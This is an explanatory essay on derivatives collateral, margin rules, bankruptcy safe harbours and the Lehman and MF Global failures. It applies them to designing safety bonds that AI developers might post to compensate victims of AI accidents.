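Under the international standard, initial margin must cover an extreme but plausible loss with 99% confidence over ten days. This means roughly that the margin would have been enough in 99 out of 100 ten-day periods in the stretch of history a firm uses. The history can't be longer than five years and must include a period of severe financial stress. Otherwise firms would collect too little in calm markets and then all demand more in a crisis.

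A simplified calculation shows how this works for the swap. Suppose the swap rate moves by about 0.06 percentage points on a typical day (its standard deviation). At $400,000 for each 0.01 points, that changes the swap's value by $2.4 million. Over ten days some of the ups and downs cancel out, so if each day's move is independent of the last, the typical change grows by the square root of ten, to about $7.6 million. In a normal distribution, 99% of outcomes fall below 2.33 standard deviations, so the initial margin is:

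*2.33 × $2.4 million × √10 ≈ $17.7 million*

Extreme market moves happen more often than a normal distribution predicts, which is another reason to include a crisis in the data. Firms that don't want to use a model can use a fixed schedule instead. For long-dated interest rate contracts, the schedule requires 4% of the notional amount, or $20 million here. Two financial firms with no other trades between them would not have to post either amount, because both are below the €50 million allowance.

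The ten days are meant to cover the time it takes to close out the failed firm's trades and replace them. Procedure takes up some of that time. Under the New York annex, a demand based on Monday's prices might reach the bank on Tuesday, and the transfer would then be due on Wednesday. If nothing arrives and the company gives notice on Thursday, the missed transfer doesn't count as a default until the end of the following Monday. By then the market has had a week to move, although the company could act sooner if the bank filed for bankruptcy.

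Finding a replacement can also be slow because the standard covers trades outside clearing houses, many of which are too unusual to clear. Few dealers trade them, and it can be hard to agree on a price. Regulators also wanted margin on these trades to reflect their greater risk, partly to encourage firms to use clearing houses where they can. A clearing house that could replace the swap in five days would need about 30% less margin by the same formula. These reasons justify a long period, but not ten days over eight or twelve, so the exact number looks like a judgement call.

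The standard also assumes that firms exchange variation margin daily. Firms that exchange it less often must add the days between exchanges to the period their initial margin covers, because the last payment could be that much older when a firm fails. Adding five days would raise the initial margin in the example by about 22%, to $21.7 million.

The 99% figure doesn't measure how bad the remaining 1% of outcomes could be. That is tolerable for interest rates, which have a long record of daily prices, but harder to accept for AI catastrophes, which have no such record.

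### Who owns the collateral?

The bank can post its bonds in more than one legal form. Under the New York annex, the bank gives the company a security interest in the bonds, so the bank still owns them but the company can sell them if the bank defaults. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the company may also sell, lend or pledge the bonds in its own business before any default. It still has to return collateral when the exposure falls, but it may no longer have the bonds the bank posted.

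The English annex uses title transfer, which means the company becomes the outright owner of the bonds and owes the bank equivalent ones in return. The annex states that it creates no security interest. Nomura's *ISDA Credit Support Documentation, User's Guides and Guidelines* explains that it relies on netting instead. If the bank defaults, what it owes on the swap and what the company owes for the bonds go into one calculation. ISDA's *Exhibit English-NEW* (2016), a later version for variation margin, makes this possible by treating the collateral arrangement as another trade under the master agreement.

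If the bank defaults on the Monday in the example, both forms lead to the same result. Under New York law, the company sells the bonds for about $15.3 million and still has a claim for $9.7 million. Under English law, the bank owes $25 million, the company owes about $15.3 million for the bonds, and the difference is again $9.7 million. Both calculations count the bonds at their full price, as the Lloyds contract does at this stage. The form matters more if the company goes bankrupt while holding too much collateral, because it may determine whether the bank can reclaim the excess as its own property or only claim money as a creditor. The form isn't strictly tied to the governing law, since ISDA also publishes an English-law document that creates a security interest.

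Title transfer looks like a poor fit for a safety bond. It relies on netting, which requires two parties to owe each other money, and an AI developer has no such dealings with the strangers it might harm. Someone would also have to own the posted money on those strangers' behalf for years before any accident.

### The segregated account

The party collecting initial margin must be able to get it immediately if the other side defaults, but the party posting it must be protected if the collector goes bankrupt. The rules therefore require the collector to keep the margin separate from its own assets, and allow reuse only in narrow circumstances. Firms commonly do this by putting the assets in a segregated account with an independent custodian. Both parties and the custodian sign a control agreement that sets whose instructions the custodian must follow.

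ISDA (2011) published a form for adding such an account to the New York annex. The form assumes that only one side posts the extra collateral, as would happen with a safety bond. If the bank posts it, the assets go to the custodian. The company keeps its security interest in them but gives up its usual rights to hold them or use them in its business. The bank adds assets when the requirement rises and gets some back when it falls.

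If the bank defaults, the company can send the custodian a "notice of exclusive control" to claim the assets. If the company defaults, the bank can send a "pledgor access notice" to recover them. The parties can agree that each must warn the other a set number of business days before sending its notice, and that the other may object. An objection from the bank would delay the company only until the bank withdrew it, a court ruled for the company or an agreed deadline passed, whichever came first.

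The parties can also name an "indisputable event" that removes both the need for a warning and the right to object. The form's options are all types of bankruptcy event. The strictest requires proof, which can be a copy of the bankruptcy petition, a court order, or reports from two of six listed news organisations. The custodian can check documents like these without judging who is in the right. Another optional clause lets the company take only what it needs to cover the bank's debt, leaving the rest for the bank.

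This arrangement is the closest of the three to the escrow behind Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini's AI risk bonds, except that the assets would be the developer's own. A developer could put government bonds into such an account without handing them to a regulator or a rival, but couldn't spend them unnoticed.

Derivatives collateral depends on a default that is easy to prove and a creditor who is ready to act. A bankruptcy leaves a court record on the day it begins, but showing that a particular AI model caused a blackout could take months. A safety bond would also need a trustee or public authority with the power to send the custodian a notice on behalf of the victims.

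The custodian could also fail. ISDA's form has alternative clauses that assign this risk to one side or the other, and the risk affects what collateral the parties post. ISDA's annual margin survey (2026) found that cash made up only 1.6% of the initial margin that large firms collected under the regulations. Cash in a custodian's account is generally safe if the other trading party fails, but may not be if the custodian does. Securities are easier to protect, so a safety bond would probably be better held in government bonds than in cash.

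### How much collateral is there?

The survey covers the firms with the largest derivatives exposures. At the end of 2025 they held $524.7 billion of initial margin on uncleared derivatives, up 21.7% in a year, and $1,038.8 billion of variation margin, up 4%. Regulations required about four-fifths of the initial margin. These sums are far larger than the $100 billion harm used in earlier examples, but no firm can draw on the whole amount, because each part of it is reserved for the trades between two parties.

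The Basel Committee and IOSCO's *Review of the implementation of margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (December 2025) found no material problems with how the system works and proposed no changes. Among the banks it studied, initial margin collected rose from 0.03% of the notional amount in 2012 to 0.16% in 2024. Regulators had expected about 0.5%. They suggested that firms might have moved more trades to clearing houses or chosen trading partners in ways that reduced their margin, and they didn't take the gap as a sign that the requirements were too low.

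The review is good evidence that firms now post much more collateral than they used to, but weaker evidence that the amounts would be enough if a large dealer failed. Banks took part voluntarily, and the data on variation margin were so inconsistent that the analysis concentrated on initial margin. The review also found that more than 90% of initial margin is calculated with a single model, ISDA's SIMM, so an error in that model would affect nearly everyone at once.

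Collateral can strain the firms that post it. When Covid disrupted markets, variation margin calls on uncleared derivatives rose from $0.9 trillion in February 2020 to $3.7 trillion in March. Initial margin rose much less, partly because SIMM, the standard model for calculating it, responds slowly to market turmoil. An AI developer would probably also find it easier to plan for a steady requirement than for one that jumped after every alarming incident, but a steady bond could lag behind the risk.

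### How clearing houses share the loss

In a cleared trade, the bank and its customer each have a contract with a clearing house instead of with each other. The clearing house collects margin from both. At the end of 2025, major clearing houses required $423.5 billion of initial margin for interest rate derivatives and for credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults.

Clearing houses also have a default fund that every member pays into in advance. Suppose a member fails and closing its trades costs $130 million more than its variation margin covers. The clearing house first uses the member's initial margin, say $100 million, and then its $10 million contribution to the fund. The clearing house then typically puts in some of its own money, say $5 million. The other members' contributions cover the remaining $15 million. Those members therefore have a reason to care how much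 margin the clearing house collects from everyone else.

This order of payment could be useful for AI developers. Friedman's scheme has the same order but sets no money aside. The mutual that Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose wouldn't necessarily hold a large deposit from each developer to use before everyone else's money. A clearing house's shared fund can be fairly small because initial margin should absorb nearly all of a failed member's losses. If each developer's bond covered only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe, a shared fund would face the same problem as a mutual with few members.

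## Who gets the collateral when one side goes bankrupt?

Suppose a swap dealer goes bankrupt owing a manufacturer $100 million, and the manufacturer holds $90 million of the dealer's government bonds as collateral. The manufacturer can sell the bonds and keep the $90 million. It claims the other $10 million as an unsecured creditor. If the dealer's unsecured creditors get 30 cents on the dollar, the manufacturer receives another $3 million, so it loses $7 million. Without collateral, it would have lost $70 million.

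Two sets of rules produce this result, and people often confuse them. Property law gives the manufacturer a claim on the bonds ahead of the dealer's other creditors. The derivatives safe harbours, a group of exemptions in the US Bankruptcy Code, let the manufacturer sell the bonds at once and keep collateral it received just before the bankruptcy. A bank that lends against a factory has the same kind of priority claim but can't use the exemptions.

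| The manufacturer's position | What it recovers | When |
|---|---|---|
| No collateral | $30m | When the estate pays its unsecured creditors, possibly years later |
| A valid security interest, but no safe harbour | About $93m, if the bonds hold their value | After the court lifts the stay or the case ends |
| A valid security interest and the safe harbours | $93m | $90m within days, and the rest when the estate pays |

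In this example, the property right is worth $63 million to the manufacturer. The safe harbours mainly make the money arrive sooner, which matters to anyone who must replace a swap while prices are moving. They can also change the amount recovered. If the dealer had handed over $30 million of the bonds in the month before its bankruptcy, a creditor without the safe harbours might have to return them as a preference, and would then recover only about $72 million.

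### A claim that survives the bankruptcy

State law generally determines who owns what in a US bankruptcy. The estate gets only what the debtor owned, so a valid security interest in the dealer's bonds remains valid after the dealer files.

For bonds or cash in a custodian's account, the creditor needs legal control of the account. Mayer Brown's *Collateral Provider Insolvency (including 2016 Credit Support Documents)* (2016), a legal opinion written for ISDA, explains that control under New York law requires the custodian to agree to follow the creditor's instructions without further consent from the debtor. The debtor can still trade the bonds or substitute others, and the custodian's duty can depend on conditions such as a notice of default. But if the debtor can block the creditor's instructions, the creditor may not have control.

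An AI developer that posts a safety bond would want the right to object before anyone took its money, and ISDA's custody form lets the posting party object for a limited time. If an objection could block payment indefinitely, victims might lose their priority over the developer's other creditors.

A custodian bank normally ranks ahead of an outside creditor for anything the account's owner owes the bank, so the custody agreement should put the bank's claims behind the creditor's.

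When an ordinary lender fails to complete these steps, the bankruptcy trustee can usually cancel its security interest, and the lender becomes an unsecured creditor. The safe harbours restrict this power for derivatives collateral. A safety bond outside the safe harbours would lack this protection, so its paperwork would have to be right from the start.

### What the safe harbours allow

The safe harbours cover several kinds of financial contract besides swaps. A forward contract is an agreement to buy something, usually a commodity, at a later date. A repo is a sale of securities with a promise to buy them back, which works like a short-term loan. A master netting agreement links several kinds of contract.

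| What the creditor wants to do | Ordinary creditor | Derivatives creditor | Sections of the Bankruptcy Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a contract because the other side is bankrupt | Usually can't | Can | 560 for swaps; 561 across several kinds of contract |
| Sell collateral and offset debts | Has to wait, unless the court lifts the stay | Can do so at once | 362(b)(17) for swaps; (6) for securities, commodity and forward contracts; (7) for repos; (27) for master netting agreements |
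| Keep what it received before the bankruptcy | May have to return preferences and underpriced transfers | Can keep it, except in cases of deliberate fraud | 546(g) for swaps; (e) for securities, commodity and forward contracts; (f) for repos; (j) for master netting agreements |

Many business contracts have a clause that ends them if one side goes bankrupt. Courts normally refuse to enforce these clauses, because the estate may need the contract or be able to sell it. Swaps are an exception. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 560*, a bankruptcy court can't delay or limit a swap participant's contractual right to end the swap because of the bankruptcy. A swap participant is anyone who had a swap with the bankrupt company before it filed, so the manufacturer qualifies.

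*The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (Fleming and Sarkar, 2014) divides close-out netting into four steps. The surviving party ends all the trades under the master agreement, values each one, adds up the gains and losses, and then pays or claims the single sum that remains after counting the collateral.

The $100 million in the example might come from two swaps. The dealer owes $160 million on one, and the manufacturer owes $60 million on the other. If the dealer's trustee could keep the second swap and abandon the first, the manufacturer would have to pay the $60 million in full. Without collateral, it would recover 30% of the $160 million, or $48 million, for a net loss of $12 million. With netting, it claims $100 million and receives $30 million. Netting therefore improves its position by $42 million, as much as an extra $60 million of collateral would.

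The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 561* extends netting across different kinds of contract, so that a gain on a swap can offset a loss on a repo, but only if the surviving party could have ended each contract separately. Under section 562, the parties value the contracts as of the day they ended or, if there was no reasonable way to price them that day, as of the first later day when there was. Whoever argues for the later date has to prove that no reasonable price existed earlier.

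The manufacturer then needs to sell the bonds, which the automatic stay in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 362* would normally prevent. An ordinary secured creditor can ask the court to lift the stay or to grant "adequate protection", such as cash payments if the collateral is losing value. The manufacturer doesn't have to ask, because subsection (b)(17) exempts its rights under any security agreement related to the swap. Mayer Brown concludes that the control agreement with the custodian can itself count as a swap agreement if it is closely enough related to the trades.

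The last group of exemptions covers the weeks or months before the bankruptcy. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 546* prevents the trustee from recovering transfers that the debtor made in connection with a swap before it filed. This overrides both the rule on preferences and the rule against constructive fraud, which lets an estate undo a deal in which an insolvent company gave away too much, even if nobody meant harm.

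Section 546 makes an exception for actual fraud, meaning a transfer that the debtor made intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. The manufacturer could keep bonds that the dealer posted to meet an ordinary margin call the day before it filed, but the trustee could try to recover extra bonds that the dealer handed over to hide them from its other creditors.

Creditors have tried to get around section 546. In *Whyte v. Barclays*, a trustee sued a bank under state fraud law, using claims that creditors had assigned to the trustee. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *District Court Rejects Trustee’s “Clever” Assignment of Fraudulent Transfer Claims* (2013) describes how the judge dismissed the case under the swap exemption. An appeals court agreed in 2016.

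A company can't, however, protect an ordinary payment from a bankruptcy trustee just by sending it through a bank. In 2018 the US Supreme Court considered a payment for shares that had passed through banks on its way from the buyer to the seller. In its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court told judges to look at the whole transfer that the trustee is attacking, not at its separate parts.

### When the holder of the collateral fails

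Now suppose the manufacturer posted the collateral. It has given the dealer $100 million of bonds but owes only $80 million when the dealer goes bankrupt. Whether the manufacturer gets the extra $20 million back depends on where the bonds are held and who owns them.

If the bonds are in a segregated account with an independent custodian, the manufacturer still owns them. It pays the $80 million it owes and recovers all the bonds. If the manufacturer posted the bonds by title transfer, the dealer owns them. Netting sets the manufacturer's $80 million debt against the dealer's obligation to return $100 million of bonds, and the manufacturer becomes an unsecured creditor for the remaining $20 million. If unsecured creditors recover 30 cents on the dollar, it receives $6 million and loses $14 million.

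The result is less predictable if the manufacturer gave the dealer only a security interest but allowed it to reuse the bonds. US courts generally let owners recover property they can trace. But if the dealer has pledged the bonds to another bank and can't get them back, the manufacturer may have only an unsecured claim.

Mayer Brown's *Collateral Taker Insolvency* (2016) concludes that a court is unlikely to find that a party posting initial margin under ISDA's New York form gave up ownership unintentionally. The form calls the arrangement a pledge and bars the holder from selling the assets, lending them or mixing them with its own. The posting party also bears the loss if the posted bonds fall in price. By contrast, a court had treated an unrestricted right to trade securities as a sign of ownership.

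Even with segregated custody, the manufacturer might have to wait for its bonds, because its right to get them back immediately is less certain than its ownership of them. Mayer Brown argues that telling the custodian to return the bonds should be exempt from the stay, as long as the manufacturer has paid what it owes. But it found no clear line of court decisions on this and expected the failed firm's other creditors to contest it. A creditor that wrongly ignores the stay can face penalties, so Mayer Brown suggests getting legal advice on whether to ask the court first.

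A developer that posted a safety bond would be in the manufacturer's position, which is another reason to use an independent custodian.

### European rules and failing banks

The US exemptions depend on the kind of contract, whereas coverage under the EU's Financial Collateral Directive of 2002 depends mainly on the kind of asset and who the parties are. The directive covers cash, securities and some bank loans. At least one side has to be a financial firm or a public body, such as a central bank. The other can be an ordinary company, unless a member state has excluded such companies.

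Under the EU's Financial Collateral Directive, a creditor with qualifying collateral can sell it without a court's approval, even after insolvency proceedings have begun. The debt it secures doesn't have to come from a derivative. The directive also requires member states to recognise title transfer and close-out netting.

It gives less protection to transfers made before the insolvency. A court can't cancel a transfer of collateral merely because the debtor made it shortly before the insolvency, but general national rules for undoing transactions from that period still apply. Section 546 of the US Bankruptcy Code blocks most such challenges unless there was actual fraud.

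A failed US bank falls outside the Bankruptcy Code, as the Congressional Research Service's *Lehman Brothers and IndyMac* explains. A receiver takes control of the bank, usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

The bank's derivatives partners must wait until 5 p.m. on the business day after the FDIC's appointment before they can end their contracts because of the failure. Before then, the FDIC can transfer the contracts to a healthier bank. If it does, the partners can no longer end them because of the original bank's failure. The FDIC can't pick out only the profitable trades, a rule that Grosshandler, Krimminger and colleagues (2017) summarise as "all or none" in *Qualified Financial Contracts and Netting under U.S. Insolvency Laws*.

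Congress created a similar procedure in 2010 for other large financial companies whose failure could endanger the financial system. EU authorities can also suspend the right to end contracts with a failing bank. The suspension can last until midnight at the end of the business day after they announce it.

If the FDIC takes over a bank on a Friday evening, it has until Monday afternoon to find a buyer. Under these rules, derivatives partners keep their collateral and netting rights but have to wait briefly before using them. Swap prices can move in that time, but the delay is much shorter than an ordinary bankruptcy stay, which can last for years.

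An AI developer would normally file under the Bankruptcy Code like any other company. Its derivatives counterparties could then end their contracts immediately, without waiting a weekend for a receiver to transfer the developer's business.

### Lehman Brothers: ending trades quickly and settling them slowly

The collapse of Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, severely tested these rules. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Lehman was party to more than 900,000 derivatives trades under more than 6,000 contracts, with a total notional value of about $35 trillion. The parent had guaranteed nearly all its subsidiaries' trades, so its bankruptcy counted as a default on them even before the subsidiaries filed.

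The safe harbours allowed Lehman's trading partners to end their contracts quickly. By 13 November, 733,000 trades had ended. Partners that would have owed Lehman money often chose not to end their contracts, and some stopped making their regular payments, arguing that Lehman was in default. They had that right under the master agreement, according to Fleming and Sarkar. The bankruptcy court then approved procedures that pushed them to negotiate.

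Settling the amounts took much longer. By July 2009, the Lehman estate had fully settled only 6% of its derivatives contracts. The figure rose to 46% by September 2010 and 84% by the end of 2012, which left about 1,000 contracts open more than four years after the collapse.

Much of the delay came from disputes over value. Under ISDA's contracts, the surviving party must work out what replacement trades would cost, but few dealers were willing to quote reasonable prices in September 2008. The Japanese bank Nomura appeared to owe Lehman $484 million before its trades ended, but it later claimed that Lehman owed it $217 million. Lehman said that Nomura had produced the $700 million difference by changing how it valued the trades.

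The termination date also caused losses. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at about 1 a.m. on a Monday, but contracts with an automatic termination clause counted as having ended the previous Friday, so their holders had no chance to buy replacements at Friday's prices.

The 30 largest bank partners claimed a total of $21.8 billion, and Lehman's 2011 plan allowed $10.3 billion. Allowing a claim only sets what the estate owes, so these banks could recover much less than $10.3 billion. The safe harbours let them act without waiting for the court, but the estate could still dispute the amounts they claimed.

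Lehman's trading partners had detailed contracts for calculating their losses, but settling their claims took years. Victims of an AI accident could wait at least as long for compensation, even if the developer's safety bond were exempt from the bankruptcy stay.

### What Lehman's creditors recovered

Partners that held enough of Lehman's collateral could use it straight away, even if Lehman had posted it just before the bankruptcy. The others had to claim the shortfall from whichever Lehman company owed it. By March 2014, three derivatives subsidiaries had paid their unsecured creditors in full. Lehman's largest derivatives subsidiary had paid about 31%, close to the 30 cents in the example. Senior unsecured creditors of the parent company had received about 27%.

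These figures also reflect bargaining. Many creditors of the parent wanted to combine all the subsidiaries' assets. The compromise gave the parent's creditors between 20% and 30% of the money due to creditors of several subsidiaries. An unsecured claim can therefore lose value in negotiations between creditors, which is another reason to have enough collateral from the start.

It is hard to tell how well collateral protected most of Lehman's trading partners. Fleming and Sarkar cite evidence that 24 of the 25 largest, by number of trades, had collateral agreements with Lehman. But some of those agreements never required Lehman to post anything, and under others it posted too little. Dealers like Lehman also generally collected initial margin from investment funds without posting any to them.

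Those funds had posted collateral to protect Lehman against their own failure, but they lost money because Lehman failed. In some cases Lehman had mixed their collateral with its own assets or pledged it to other firms. Funds that had allowed Lehman to pass on their collateral sometimes couldn't recover it at all, and those whose collateral Lehman hadn't segregated could end up as unsecured creditors.

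Trades that went through clearing houses mostly fared better. Within three weeks, LCH.Clearnet, a London clearing house, closed out 66,000 of Lehman's interest rate swaps, with a notional value of $9 trillion. Lehman's margin covered the whole loss. At the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, rival firms took over Lehman's own positions in a forced sale, and Lehman lost more than $1.2 billion, plus $100 million beyond the required margin.

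Customers of Lehman's US brokerage recovered everything. Failed brokerages go through a separate process designed to return customers' property, and the trustee transferred about 110,000 accounts worth more than $92 billion to other firms. Most of the accounts belonged to individual investors, who got them back within weeks, but many institutions waited years.

Both good custody rules and emergency lending contributed to this success. The Federal Reserve lent the brokerage between $20 billion and $28 billion a day for the first three days, which kept it running until Barclays bought much of the business. Fleming and Sarkar believe customers would have faced long delays without that money. Containment after an AI accident could depend on similar short-term funding.

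### Lehman's clients in London

Clients of Lehman's London arm had a harder time. British rules required the firm to keep client money separate from its own, but it had failed to do so for many clients. Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court decision on Lehman client money opens the door for recovery* (2012) reported client money claims of more than $3 billion for which the firm had made no provision. The firm had also put about $1 billion of client money on deposit with another Lehman company, which also failed.

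The UK Supreme Court ruled in February 2012, almost three and a half years after the collapse. As Clifford Chance explained, the court decided that the firm held client money on trust as soon as it received it, even when the money was in the firm's own accounts. This meant the firm held the money for its clients' benefit, so its ordinary creditors had no right to it.

The court also let clients whose money the firm had never segregated share in the protected pool. Hughes Hubbard's *Lehman Team Prevails in UK Supreme Court Decision* put that pool at about $2 billion. This was fairer to those clients, but clients whose money the firm had segregated correctly had to share the pool with more people. In a pooled account, one client can therefore lose money because the firm mishandled another's. If several AI developers posted safety bonds with the same custodian, holding each bond in a separate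 account would avoid this problem.

According to UKSC Blog's *Case comment in the matter of Lehman Brothers International Europe*, the ruling had two drawbacks for clients. Someone still had to identify client money in the firm's own accounts, which would delay payments to everyone. Clients also had to prove that their contracts entitled them to segregation, and money they had posted by title transfer might not qualify.

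Clients could also have property tied up in New York, because the US brokerage held assets for the London arm and its customers. By March 2013, the US trustee had distributed about $9.2 billion to the London arm to settle its own claims and those of its customers. The London arm turned out to have more assets than debts, and its administrators eventually paid ordinary creditors in full with interest. But nobody could have known that in 2008, and a hedge fund that needed its bonds that autumn could have failed while it waited.

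### MF Global's missing customer money

MF Global, a US broker, failed on 31 October 2011. US rules required it to segregate money customers deposited for futures trading, but the firm itself could move money out of the segregated accounts.

*James W. Giddens, Trustee for the Liquidation of MF Global Inc., Submits Report* (PR Newswire, 2012) describes how the broker failed. MF Global had bought European government bonds worth more than four and a half times its total equity. As confidence in the firm collapsed, lenders demanded more collateral and customers withdrew their money. In its last week, MF Global used other customers' money to meet these demands. About $1.6 billion was still missing when Giddens reported in June 2012, some $900 million of it from domestic accounts and $700 million from accounts for trading on foreign exchanges.

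MF Global's customers got their money back in stages. An early payment of $2.2 billion brought them to 72% of what they were owed, according to InvestmentNews' *MF Global clients get back 72 cents on the dollar*. Customers who traded on US futures exchanges later reached about 80%. The final payments began in April 2014, almost two and a half years after the firm failed. SIPC (2014), which oversees the protection of US brokerage customers, announced that these payments brought the total to $6.7 billion for 26,000 customers, or 100% of their claims.

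This recovery depended heavily on the firm's other assets. JPMorgan Chase had returned about $608 million to the trustee by June 2012, most of which was not segregated customer money. The CFTC's *Customers of MF Global Inc. to Begin Receiving Final Restitution Payments* (2014) reports that MF Global admitted misusing customer funds and agreed to repay $1.212 billion of losses. The bankruptcy court let the trustee cover the remaining shortfall with money from the firm's general estate. Even so, general unsecured creditors outside the corporate group had received 95% of their claims by the time the case closed, according to PR Newswire's *Court Approves Closing of MF Global Inc. Estate* (2016).

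An AI developer might not have enough left to do the same. In the earlier example, victims and suppliers claim $104 billion after a $100 billion harm, but the developer has only $24 billion of assets. If the developer had already spent a $1 billion safety bond that it was supposed to keep separate, replacing the bond from the estate would mostly pay victims money they would have received anyway.

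Giddens recommended requiring brokers to segregate more than 100% of what they owe customers and making directors and officers civilly liable for any shortfall. Both measures would give managers more reason to be careful, but the firm could still move the money. An AI developer running out of cash would face the same temptation as MF Global, so the custodian of its safety bond should need approval from someone other than the developer before releasing any of the bond to it.

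## Could a safety bond use the bankruptcy exemptions for derivatives?

Under current law, a safety bond probably couldn't use the US exemptions, which apply only to certain kinds of contract. The closest kind is a "swap agreement", but most bond designs fall outside the Bankruptcy Code's definition. A bond written to resemble a derivative would be more likely to qualify, but the exemption might protect only a small part of the money behind it.

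### What is a swap agreement?

Congress first exempted swaps in 1990. That year's law, published by GovInfo, defined them with a short list of interest rate, currency and commodity contracts, followed by "any other similar agreement". Congress greatly widened the definition in 2005. The current text of section 101(53B) of the Bankruptcy Code, also from GovInfo, lists ten groups of contracts, including swaps, options and forwards on shares, credit, emissions and the weather. A weather swap might pay a ski resort if little snow falls.

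None of the ten groups covers harm from AI. A contract that isn't on the list can still qualify if it resembles one that is and passes two tests. First, people must repeatedly deal in contracts of its type in derivatives markets, although the definition also allows for types that become common later. Second, the contract must be a swap, option, forward or similar transaction based on something like a price, an index or a numerical measure of an event with economic consequences. The number of homes that lost power in a blackout would probably be such a measure.

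The definition of a swap agreement extends to collateral and guarantees related to a swap, but only up to the damages owed on that swap. If a developer owed a bank $30 million on an interest rate swap, and the account securing that debt also held $1 billion for victims of AI accidents, the exemption would cover only $30 million. Writing a promise to victims into the bank's master agreement wouldn't help, because a master agreement counts as a swap agreement only for the trades that would qualify anyway.

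The Code is less restrictive about who gets protection. A swap participant can be a government body or a trust. The Code also protects "financial participants", which include firms with at least $1 billion of derivatives and similar contracts by notional amount, or $100 million by market value, at some point in the 15 months before the bankruptcy. Those contracts can be with other companies, so a large insurer might qualify even if it had never traded with the developer, but its size wouldn't make a safety bond a swap.

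### How far have courts stretched the definition?

One of the broadest readings of the exemptions comes from a dispute over natural gas. National Gas Distributors agreed to supply gas to the chemical company DuPont, the meat packer Smithfield and other customers at prices fixed months ahead. The distributor went bankrupt in January 2006. Its trustee sued more than 20 former customers, arguing that the company had sold them gas too cheaply while it was insolvent, and sought more than $4 million from DuPont and Smithfield. The two companies replied that their contracts were commodity forward agreements, which are on the Code's list, so the trustee couldn't recover the money.

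The bankruptcy court sided with the trustee. It viewed the agreements as ordinary supply contracts that weren't traded on a financial market and ended with the delivery of gas. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. Niemeyer (2009), in *Hutson v. E.I du Pont de Nemours & Co*, explained for the court that a forward agreement doesn't have to trade on an exchange and can involve physical delivery. The customers had used these contracts to protect themselves against changes in the gas price. Companies that rely on one such contract often sign others based on it, so undoing the first can spread losses into the wider market.

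The court did limit what counts as a commodity forward. Nearly all of the contract's expected cost has to come from the commodity itself, and the parties have to fix the price, quantity and timing when they sign. The court left the bankruptcy court to decide whether the gas contracts met these conditions. Niemeyer also complained that Congress's words "barely distinguish any major commercial contract from a swap agreement".

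That complaint might encourage someone designing a safety bond, but DuPont didn't need to show that people regularly trade contracts like its own, because commodity forwards are on the list. A contract on AI harm would have to pass that test. Giblin, in *Financial Markets in Bankruptcy Court*, recommended that courts settle doubtful cases by looking at industry custom, which would make it even harder for a safety bond to qualify because there is no established custom of trading contracts on AI harm.

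### Three designs for a bond

The simplest safety bond is a deposit. A law might require each large developer to place $1 billion with a custodian for the benefit of future victims. This deposit would almost certainly not qualify for the exemptions, because it would secure damages claims rather than a swap. The developer and the regulator wouldn't be trading anything, and the payout would depend on a court's award, not on a price or measurement. Victims could still have a valid security interest in the money, but they would need another way around the automatic stay.

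In a surety bond, the surety, usually an insurer, promises to pay victims if the developer doesn't, and the developer promises to repay the surety. The definition of a swap agreement includes guarantees and promises of repayment only if they relate to a swap, so it doesn't cover a guarantee of damages for an AI accident.

The missing exemption might not matter to victims, since they would be claiming the surety's money, but it would matter more to the surety. If the surety had taken $300 million of collateral from the developer and then paid victims $1 billion, it would have to wait for permission to sell that collateral. It would probably charge for this risk in advance, which would make the bond more expensive.

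The third design has the best chance of qualifying for the exemptions. The developer could sign a contract with a public trustee, an official or institution acting for future victims. In return for a small annual fee, the developer would promise to pay $1 billion if one of its models caused a blackout affecting more than a million homes within five years, and would post government bonds as collateral. As a party to the contract, the trustee could be a swap participant, and payment would depend on a numerical measure of an event.

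The safety bond would still have to be a type of contract that people trade repeatedly. The trustee could argue that it belongs with the swaps that insurers already trade on hurricane losses. Other creditors would reply that hurricanes and AI accidents are different risks, and that a promise the government requires in exchange for a token fee isn't really a trade. A court could agree with either side. The trustee's case would be stronger if the market for AI catastrophe bonds that Reti and Weil propose became active, though it is unclear whether a contract signed before then would benefit.

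Even if the trustee won that argument, the limit on collateral could leave most of the bond unprotected. Suppose the blackout has a 1% chance of happening each year and the developer goes bankrupt on the first day for an unrelated reason. The chance of a blackout over the five years is about 4.9%, so the trustee's contract is worth roughly $49 million, ignoring interest and the fee, and the trustee could claim about that much if the contract ended then. The exemption would protect $49 million of the collateral, and the other $951 million would go back to the estate. If a stolen copy of the model caused the blackout a year later, most of the bond would already be gone.

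The trustee would do much better if the blackout happened before the bankruptcy, because the developer would then owe the full $1 billion. But the trustee would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the blackout, and the exemption wouldn't speed that up.

### Victims and insurers

A person harmed by the blackout couldn't use the exemption directly, because section 560 protects only the contractual rights of swap participants and financial participants. GovInfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* includes among those rights some that arise from common law or normal business practice, even if unwritten. But a victim's claim for damages still isn't a right to end a swap, because the victim has no swap with the developer and usually no contract with it at all.

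A trustee can act for AI victims. In a Lehman Brothers case, a federal appeals court held that trustees could use rights that a swap participant had transferred to them. So the victims' trustee could sign the contract itself or take over the rights of a company that had. The victims would then claim from the trustee, so their protection would depend on its willingness to act and its rules for dividing the money.

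The distinction between insurance and derivatives makes it harder to choose a contract. An ordinary liability policy pays for damage the insured company must compensate, whereas many derivatives pay a fixed or calculated sum whether or not the buyer has lost anything. Before 2008, Lehman bought protection against defaults by a group of about 260 borrowers. In *Belmont Park Investments PTY Limited v BNY Corporate Trustee Services Limited*, Collins (2011) noted that the contract expressly stated that it was not insurance and didn't require Lehman to prove a loss, or even to have lent to those borrowers.

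A safety bond would look more like insurance if it paid victims' proven losses, and more like a derivative if it paid a fixed sum, such as $1 billion after a blackout of a certain size. The fixed sum might be far more or less than victims needed. The Bankruptcy Code's definition applies only in bankruptcy, so a state regulator could still treat the contract as insurance and require its seller to have a licence.

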